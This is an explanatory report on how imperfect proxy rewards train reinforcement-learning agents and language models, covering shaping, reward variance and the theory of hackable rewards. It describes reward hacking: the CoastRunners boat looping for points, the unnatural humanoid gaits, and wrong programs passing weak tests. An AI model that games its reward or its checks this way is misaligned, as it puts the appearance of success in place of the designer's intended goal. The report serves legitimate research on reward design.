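# Imperfect proxy rewards as a teaching signal for the intended reward

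## The reward a designer writes and the reward the designer means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the agent so that the scores go up. The rule that assigns the scores is called a reward function. Engineers use this method on simulated robots, game players and chatbots. They can seldom write a reward function that captures everything they want, so they write a simpler one, called a proxy, that works in the cases they have thought of. Researchers study how much a proxy can still teach an agent, when it leads to behaviour the designer didn't want, and how to infer from it what the designer meant.

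*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an early case, in which OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean good racing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in a circle, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without finishing the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The agent had learned to earn a high score, but the score was a poor measure of the racing OpenAI wanted.

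### Returns, regret and the design problem

In each state, an agent picks an action, and the next state depends on that action and on chance. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. A complete run of states and actions is a trajectory, written τ. A world model describes which states exist, which actions are available, and how likely each next state is, but not the rewards.

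A reward function gives each trajectory a number, normally by adding up rewards along the way. Write R(τ) for the true reward, which would score a run exactly as the designer intends, and R′(τ) for the proxy reward, which the agent actually receives. One policy can produce many trajectories, because chance enters, so the useful quantity is the average over them, the expected return:

J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn by running π

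J′(π) is the same average for the proxy. Training raises J′. The designer cares about J, which usually nobody can compute, since nobody has R in written form. Regret is the shortfall in J:

regret(π) = max J − J(π)

The maximum is over all available policies, so a policy with zero regret does as well as any of them by the designer's own standard.

Much of the theory assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable facts about a run such as the number of grass cells a robot crossed. With features φ₁ to φₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ,

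R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

A mistake in the proxy is then a wrong weight. In these terms, the CoastRunners score had a positive weight on targets hit and no weight on progress around the course. The assumption is convenient but fairly strong, because no choice of weights will fix the proxy if no feature on the list corresponds to what the designer cares about.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the choice of a reward as a problem in its own right. It uses "fitness", in an evolutionary sense, for what this report calls the true reward. For a given agent and range of environments, the optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest average fitness when it learns from that reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines this reward design problem with four parts: a true reward R, a world model M,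 a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and an agent model π(τ | R′, M), which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent is given the proxy R′. The designer looks for the R′ that maximizes the expected true reward.

The agent model belongs in that list because the best proxy depends on who will be learning from it. A perfect optimiser should get R, but a limited learner may do better with something else, as an experiment by Singh and colleagues showed. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness itself, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The best one gave a penalty of 0.05 when the agent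 was both hungry and thirsty and 0.01 when it was only hungry. The sizes of the rewards also mattered, since some made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent drank often and gained little fitness.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer, rather than the agent, as fallible. The proxy differs from R because people forget things and misjudge weights. Both situations are common, and you can't tell from the written numbers which one produced them. For example, a designer could add a thirst penalty as a clever way to teach the agent, or because they misunderstood what the agent was for.

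### Where proxies come from

The oldest source of proxy rewards is a formula that someone writes by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked other researchers how they had arrived at the rewards in their published driving systems. All eight teams that described their process had, in some form, written a weighted sum, trained the system, looked at the driving, adjusted the weights or features, and trained again.

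Language models now do much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model drafts reward functions as Python code, an ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions that all passed the code checks, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0 to 89 percent. Most of the drafts are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

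The same study found that the hand-written rewards shipped with a humanoid-robot benchmark have a flaw much like the one in CoastRunners. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much. Only two people did the rating, both of them authors, but a larger panel isn't needed to recognize that a robot rocking in place is not walking.

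A designer can also learn a proxy from data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for language models. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's output then serves as the reward. This setting is simpler than a boat race because the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and one reward arrives for the complete answer. Some developers prompt an existing language model to judge the answers instead of collecting human comparisons.

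Automatic checks are the third source. In programming tasks they are usually unit tests, small pieces of code that run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. Engineers often call such rewards "verifiable", which overstates what passing the tests shows. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct, so a failure is much better evidence than a pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counts about three tests per task in MBPP, a common collection of short Python problems, compared with about 105 in an extended version. Zhang also cites an audit of two other public benchmarks in which at least one wrong solution passed the tests for 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks. The same wrong program passes the same weak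 tests every time, so these errors do not average out as random noise would.

### Definition, training aid or evidence

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning treats the reward as the definition of the goal, so good behaviour is whatever earns the most reward. This rests on the reward hypothesis, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* quotes as saying that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that some reward function could express the designer's goal, and the one the designer wrote may not. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the designer's preferences from the learning signal the agent receives, and allows that the designer may observe things the agent cannot.

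A reward used as a training aid need not have the right values, as long as it produces an agent that behaves well. The thirst penalty is one example. Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalise the idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, where designers can choose an agent's rewards to make up for its limitations. DeepMind (2020) also reads the boat race this way, treating the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make racing easier to learn. However, those points also changed which policy was best.

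Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence about the intended reward, R. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it is evidence about R only in those situations.

A small example, adapted from the grid world in *Inverse Reward Design*, shows how a proxy reward can differ from the true reward. A robot must cross a yard to a target. The designer writes a proxy that gives 10 points for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each cell of dirt and 2 for each cell of grass. In the training environment, every yard has a straight dirt path to the target with grass on either side. The designer never thinks of lava, so the proxy has no penalty for it, although the true reward would subtract 20 per cell. The deployment environment is a yard with three routes: five cells of lava, four cells of grass in a straight line, or a detour over six cells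 of dirt.

| Route | Proxy return | True return | Regret | Robot that takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 10 | −90 | 94 | Treats the proxy as the definition |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keeps the habit that training left |
| Dirt | 4 | 4 | 0 | Treats the proxy as evidence, and is cautious |

The robot that takes the proxy as its goal plans afresh in the new yard and finds that lava is free.

Under the training-aid view, the proxy affects the robot only through training. The straight line to the target always ran over dirt in training, so the robot may well have learned to head straight for the target, which in this yard means crossing the grass. A designer who dislikes the result can add this yard to the training set, raise the penalty for grass to 5 and train again. A penalty of 5 overstates how much the designer minds grass, but this is acceptable if the retrained robot walks on dirt.

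The robot that treats the proxy as evidence considers several possible true rewards, for example with lava worth −20, 0 or +20 per cell. No training yard contained lava, so the designer could have written the same proxy under any of them, and all three remain equally likely. If the robot then picks the route with the best worst case, it takes the dirt. It needs this caution because the three lava weights average to zero, so a robot that planned with the average would walk into the lava just as the literal one does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out more generally that planning for the expected reward ignores the uncertainty. This report later describes inverse reward design, their method for computing that uncertainty.

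### Learning from rewards, learning from choices

Most reward-based training of language models uses policy gradient methods. The model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm makes outputs that score above the model's current average more likely and the others less likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the rate in a simplified setting. Each output y has a logit, a number that the model converts into a probability, and in the simplest case the logit changes at the rate

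π(y) × (R′(y) − J′(π))

An output with an excellent score gains very little probability if the model almost never produces it, so the effect of a proxy depends on the starting policy as well as on the scores. Engineers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model from before this stage of training.

Reward models need a link between scores and human judgements. A preference judgement is a person's statement that one trajectory or output is better than another, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states it in this form:

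P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88 percent chance. To fit a reward model, engineers replace R with R′ in the formula and adjust the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

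Bradley–Terry is a special case of a more general model of human choice, the noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) chooser. Faced with a set of options, this chooser picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / (sum of exp(β·R(c′)) over all options c′)

The parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how many kinds of behaviour fit the formula. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, and someone who writes a proxy has chosen it from all the proxies they might have written, each judged by the behaviour it would produce. An assumption about how someone chooses a proxy is called a designer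 model. One of the formula's limits, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, is that it describes people who fail to act perfectly on a reward but does not by itself describe people who are still finding out what they like.

The agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the true reward from such choices. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate R, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that R would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the robot in the yard gives even odds to two candidates, one that penalizes grass by 2 a cell, as written, and one that penalizes it by 1, the same as dirt. The designer then chooses the dirt detour over the grass route. If the grass penalty is 2, the detour is better by 2, and with β = 1 the designer would choose it 88 percent of the time. If the penalty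 is 1, the grass route is better by 2, and the designer would choose the detour only 12 percent of the time. The robot's probability for the higher penalty therefore rises from 50 to 88 percent after one choice. With β = 0.1, the same choice raises it only to 55 percent.

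## What makes an imperfect reward a good teacher

Designers sometimes reward an agent for things they don't ultimately care about, usually because the reward they do care about arrives too rarely to learn from. A robot that scores a point only when it reaches a target may wander for a long time before it scores, and until then no action looks better than any other. Shaping rewards given along the way let the robot start learning sooner. Designers who add them make R′ differ from R on purpose, and some ways of adding them are much safer than others.

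### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress toward the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every lap. For example, if the agent earns 1 for each metre it moves closer and there is no penalty for moving away, a lap that goes 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10, and the agent can repeat it forever. The boat race went wrong in a similar way. DeepMind's general explanation is that shaping rewards can change the best policy if they are not "potential-based".

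Ng, Harada and Russell proposed potential-based shaping in 1999. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. If γ is 1, riding 10 metres closer adds 10 to the total reward and riding 10 metres back subtracts 10, so the lap adds nothing.

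To see why this works for every policy, add up the extra rewards over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same thing happens at every later state, and after T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did. With discounted returns,

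J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀)

for every policy π. Subtracting the same constant from every policy's return can't change which policy is best, or the order of the rest.

When γ is below 1, the shaping rewards around a loop don't sum to exactly zero. A bicycle that leaves state s and returns to it after n steps receives a total of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is slightly positive if the potential at s is negative. But the lap also delays the shaping reward still to come, which reduces its discounted value by exactly the amount the lap gained.

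The rule about final states is easy to break. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it also covers the state where a training run stops at a time limit. Each step's shaping reward cancels the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last state to cancel its potential. They also note that no other kind of shaping has the same guarantee unless the designer makes assumptions about the true reward or how the environment works.

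The argument holds even if Φ is a poor guess. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this. Its potentials come from a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, and the best policy stays the same even if the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal. In theory, the guarantee also holds if the potentials change during training. The guarantee is harder to keep in modern training systems, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions it needs there. For example, many agents relearn from stored experience, and if some of the stored rewards came from an old potential and others from a newer one, the terms may no longer cancel.

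A bad potential can still waste a lot of time. Many agents keep a table of Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives potential-based rewards with one that doesn't receive them but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates, and they also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values. So potential-based shaping amounts to giving the agent a first guess, which experience later corrects.

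Even an accurate potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko used the exact state values under the best policy as the potential for an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid between opposite corners. The agent converged fast when all Q-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or at −1. The shaped reward for the best action in each state was exactly zero, so an agent that started at 1 had to try every action, perhaps several times, before it could identify the best one. An agent that started at −1 could settle on a poor action it happened to try early. Shaping can also penalize small steps forward. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of 50, any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.5 gets a negative shaping reward.

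*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, but that learning was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms. This lower sensitivity may be more useful than the gain in speed, because much of reward design consists of adjusting weights.

### Limited agents and the true reward

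The policy that is best under R remains best after potential-based shaping. But a limited agent may be unable to find or carry out that policy, and the designer may then do better with a reward that favours a different one. The thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found is an example.

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on agents with known limitations. They simulated a bird that lives on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors and eats worms, which appear one at a time at the ends of the corridors. The true reward is 1 per worm. In one version, the bird can't see a worm unless it is standing on it, and it can't remember which corridors it has checked. With the true reward, this bird ate fewer than 0.00001 worms per step, compared with the 0.006 it would have eaten by moving at random. The researchers then added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place,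 and searched for the best weights. The best reward weighted the bonus at 0.99 and eating at 0.15, and with it the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. A bird that could keep track of where it had looked ate 0.115.

The bonus permanently changes the bird's behaviour. The bird keeps exploring and never settles on a route, which makes sense because it can't know where the next worm is. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) contrasts this with shaping, which aims to speed up learning without changing what the agent eventually learns to do. The best reward for a limited agent often leads to behaviour that the true reward would not produce even in the long run.

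Another version of the grid has a dark room in the middle, covering two cells that the agent can't tell apart. With the true reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model of the world predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for places where the agent's predictions fail, along with a small bonus for trying new things. The agent then took the longer route around the room and caught 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138 and almost as many as the 0.0903 of the best policy that avoids the room. On a grid where a fan blew the agent backwards, the same reward weights led to 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for weights chosen for that grid and 0.0335 for the true reward.

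The advantage shrinks as agents get more capable. When Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, the altered reward sometimes made up for two missing steps of planning. At eight steps, enough to foresee a meal from anywhere on the grid, it made no difference. They conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward other than the designer's own. The researchers found these rewards by trying many candidates and measuring the true reward each one produced, which a designer who can't write down R can't do.

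### Reward variance

Potential-based shaping has no effect on learning in the simplest language-model setting. The run ends right after the answer, so the extra reward is minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every answer. This constant drops out of R′(y) − J′(π), the quantity that drives learning. To make a language model learn faster, a designer has to change the reward differences between answers.

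Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance:

Var(R′) = E[(R′(y) − J′(π))²], with y drawn from π

This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn answers. It depends on both the policy and the reward model, because answers the policy is unlikely to give contribute little.

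Suppose a language model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and almost never gives answer C, which is gibberish. Two reward models both rank A above B and B above C, so both are perfectly accurate. One scores the answers 0.9, 0.1 and −1, and the other scores them 0.51, 0.50 and −1. With the first reward model, the logit of A initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the second, the rate is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025, which is 80 times slower, because nearly all of the second model's range separates gibberish from the other answers, a distinction the policy doesn't need to learn. Multiplying the second model's scores by 80 would make the rates equal, but C would then score −80, and engineers commonly keep rewards on a standard scale.

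One way to picture this is to think of the average reward as the height of a landscape and training as walking uphill. When the variance is low the ground is nearly flat. You might hope that it gets steeper after a few steps, but Razin and colleagues proved that this can't happen quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when the variance is low. From this they derive a minimum for the time it takes the average reward to rise by a given amount:

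time ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance here is the initial policy's average over the training prompts. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The real slowdown can be much larger than the bound implies. For the two reward models above, the variance differs by a factor of 6,400 and the bound by a factor of only about 19, but learning starts 80 times more slowly with the lower-variance model. The bound applies to gains in both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

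Perfect accuracy therefore guarantees very little about speed. Razin and colleagues show that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good answer and puts nearly all the other answers in the wrong order. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models are fast and some are slow, so the result doesn't imply that accurate ones are bad teachers. Accuracy matters more in other uses of a reward model, such as best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking counts there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

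Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts paired with Pythia's own outputs rather than outputs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their ranking. They then put all the rewards on the same scale and measured them on the starting policy.

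| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Simulated true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

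After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the gain in simulated true reward correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and at −0.283 with accuracy on Pythia's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.940. Pythia improved much more slowly when trained on the compressed reward than on less accurate ones. Even the uncompressed true reward had a lower variance than all five learned proxies, and for the first couple of epochs Pythia gained more true reward by training on a proxy than on the true reward.

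The negative correlation for accuracy deserves little weight. It comes from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but have low variance, and they say the relationship can differ with other reward models. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's outputs rise together, so we can't tell from them which one matters. The compressed reward is better evidence because compression changes the variance without changing the ranking.

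The proxies' early lead also didn't last. When Pythia trained on the proxies for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner than when it trained on the true reward directly, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. High variance doesn't prevent this. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, one reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model varied from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model.

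### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread, but it can't be used to identify which outputs are scored wrongly. Shang and colleagues work out which outputs each possible error shifts probability toward during training. They start from the rate at which an output's logit changes, given earlier as π(y) × (R′(y) − J′(π)).

Many errors in a proxy reward are benign. An output that scores below the policy's current average becomes less likely, so it makes little difference whether it scores −0.9 or −0.5, unless it is one of the best outputs and should become more likely. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces also has little effect. When people discuss harmful errors, they usually mean a bad output that scores higher than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking.

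Some errors actually speed up learning, and these involve mediocre outputs. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best output a probability of 1 percent, the mediocre one 30 percent, and each of 69 poor outputs 1 percent. The average reward is then −0.44. If the agent trains on the true reward, the logits of the two better outputs start to rise at these rates:

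- best output: 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) = 0.014
- mediocre output: 0.30 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.372

The mediocre output's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best output's, despite the lower reward, because the policy produces the mediocre output 30 times as often. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the best output becomes less likely even though its logit is rising. Suppose the mediocre output eventually has 99.9 percent of the probability and the best one has 0.1 percent. The average reward is then just above 0.8, and the logit of the best output rises at only 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, about 70 times more slowly than at the start, so the policy has stalled on a fairly good output.

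If the mediocre output's reward is wrongly lowered to −1, the average falls to −0.98, the best output's logit rises at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, and every other logit falls. The policy then moves straight toward the best output. Shang and colleagues ran simulations with these rewards and saw both the stall and the direct climb, with a larger gap between them when the best output was rarer at the start. They also proved that the extra time grows without limit as the best output's starting probability, p, approaches zero. The proof guarantees that the ratio between the two times grows only as p^(−1/13), because escaping from the mediocre output takes time of at least the order of p^(−14/13), while the direct climb takes at most the order of 1/p.

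A bad output can cause the same kind of stall. If it gets a middling score and the policy produces it often, the policy may keep producing it for a long time, even though the best output still scores highest and maximising the proxy would eventually lead to it.

The theory assumes a linear softmax policy, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the output. It also assumes exact gradients, as if the training program could score every possible answer at each step, and considers only one prompt. The theorem about mediocre outputs further assumes that different outputs have nothing in common, so making one more likely doesn't directly help another. But real answers do overlap. Shang and colleagues show that if the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, learning the mediocre one need not hinder learning the best one, but if they have opposing features, the policy may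 never reach the best. A half-right proof probably shares a good deal with a right one, so it's hard to say from the theory alone how often language models stall on mediocre outputs.

### Putting the theory to use

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to define harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct only if the preferred output scores higher than all the worse ones. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if all the worse outputs score below the current policy's average, since such outputs are unlikely to gain probability. Suppose the preferred output scores 0.1, a worse output scores 0.2 and the policy's average is 0.4. The ranking is wrong, but neither output is likely to gain probability, so harm-aware accuracy counts the example as correct.

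To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models, with one to three billion parameters, using 13 reward models for each. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the largest gains, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to outputs that the language model was likely to produce, which the theory also suggests, did not consistently help. They think that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward, and that the test examples often differ from those that come up in the policy's training. Accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on the training prompts. For now, engineers still have to train with several reward models to find out which teaches best.

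The theory gives more specific advice on whether an answer that passes only some automatic checks should earn partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed both. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each instruction followed with one that gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

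Suppose a prompt contains an easy instruction, which the model follows 60 percent of the time, and a hard one, which it follows 2 percent of the time, independently. If each instruction earns half the reward, the average reward is 0.31. About 59 percent of answers follow only the easy instruction and score 0.5, which is above average, so training makes them more common. If the reward is 1 for following both instructions and 0 otherwise, these answers score below the average of 0.012, and training makes only fully correct answers more common.

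This isn't a firm rule. Shang and colleagues also found cases with a large gap between the two instructions in which the model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. If the model never gets an answer fully right, the all-or-nothing reward gives every output 0, so the reward variance is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. For models that almost never succeed at the start, Shang and colleagues point to earlier work that began with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing, which can do better than using all-or-nothing throughout.

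## When maximising the proxy harms the true objective

Razin and colleagues saw the true reward rise quickly when they trained on learned proxies, and then sometimes fall as training went on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a fall is possible. They call a true reward R and a proxy R′ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π₁ and π₂ for which

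J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁)

Switching from π₁ to π₂ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. The definition does not require that a training run would actually make the harmful switch. Skalse and colleagues chose this cautious definition because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

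In the yard with lava, switching from the dirt route to the lava route raises the proxy return from 4 to 10 and lowers the true return from 4 to −90, so the rewards are hackable. If the robot could only choose between grass and dirt, the same proxy would be unhackable.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. Consider three policies, and then a fourth that mixes two of them:

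| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin: attic on heads, nothing on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy and true rewards order the first three policies differently only where one of them has a tie. The attic has a higher proxy return than the kitchen but the same true return, and the kitchen has the same proxy return as doing nothing but a higher true return. So no switch among the three raises one return and lowers the other. Adding the coin toss makes the same two rewards hackable, because switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

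The same trick works almost everywhere. Take the best and the worst policy, and mix them in every proportion to get a scale. Any other policy has a position on this scale under the true reward and a position under the proxy. If the two positions differ, a mixture that lies between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. The only escape is for every policy to have the same position on both scales, which makes the proxy a rescaled copy of the true reward. (A constant proxy is also unhackable, but an agent can't learn anything from it.)

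The robot tosses its coin once and sticks with the outcome. In longer tasks, many agents can't do this because they choose each action from the current state alone and can't remember the toss. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for these agents too, using visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the corresponding reward, so each reward function has a single uphill direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions have different uphill directions, some small step increases the return on one and decreases it on the other. Any set of policies with room for small steps in every direction therefore contains a hackable pair. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only ones that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid this, because both sets still have that room.

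When the set of policies is finite, however, such as all the deterministic ones, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies, stopping where the two are tied, just before the reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this theorem, which fails if all the visit counts lie on one line. It also proves a similar result for agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of how their actions affect the world. When the set of policies is large, those agents can hardly avoid preferring some worse policy, and even with a finite set there is no general guarantee that they can avoid it.

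Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as "arguably too strict". A pair counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny, or if the only disagreement concerns an excellent policy that training would never find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive and judges a proxy against a reference policy instead. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust any proxy as a definition of the goal, but a designer can't use it to predict how much harm to expect. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment, which amounts to treating the reward as a training aid.

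### What can be wrong with a proxy

The simplest mistake is to omit a feature. Leaving out the kitchen was harmless as long as the robot did not choose its actions at random. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), although the true returns are 1 and 2. Roughly, omitting features is safe for deterministic policies if the omitted features together matter no more than any single feature that is kept.

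Wrong weights can do harm even when the list of features is complete. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the proxy is unhackable for deterministic policies. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their true reward is only 2.5.

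A designer may also choose a proxy that is merely correlated with the true objective in training. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for how quickly people get to work, until an agent finds a way to raise the speed without reducing commute times. More data from ordinary traffic won't reveal this error, because the two measures agree there.

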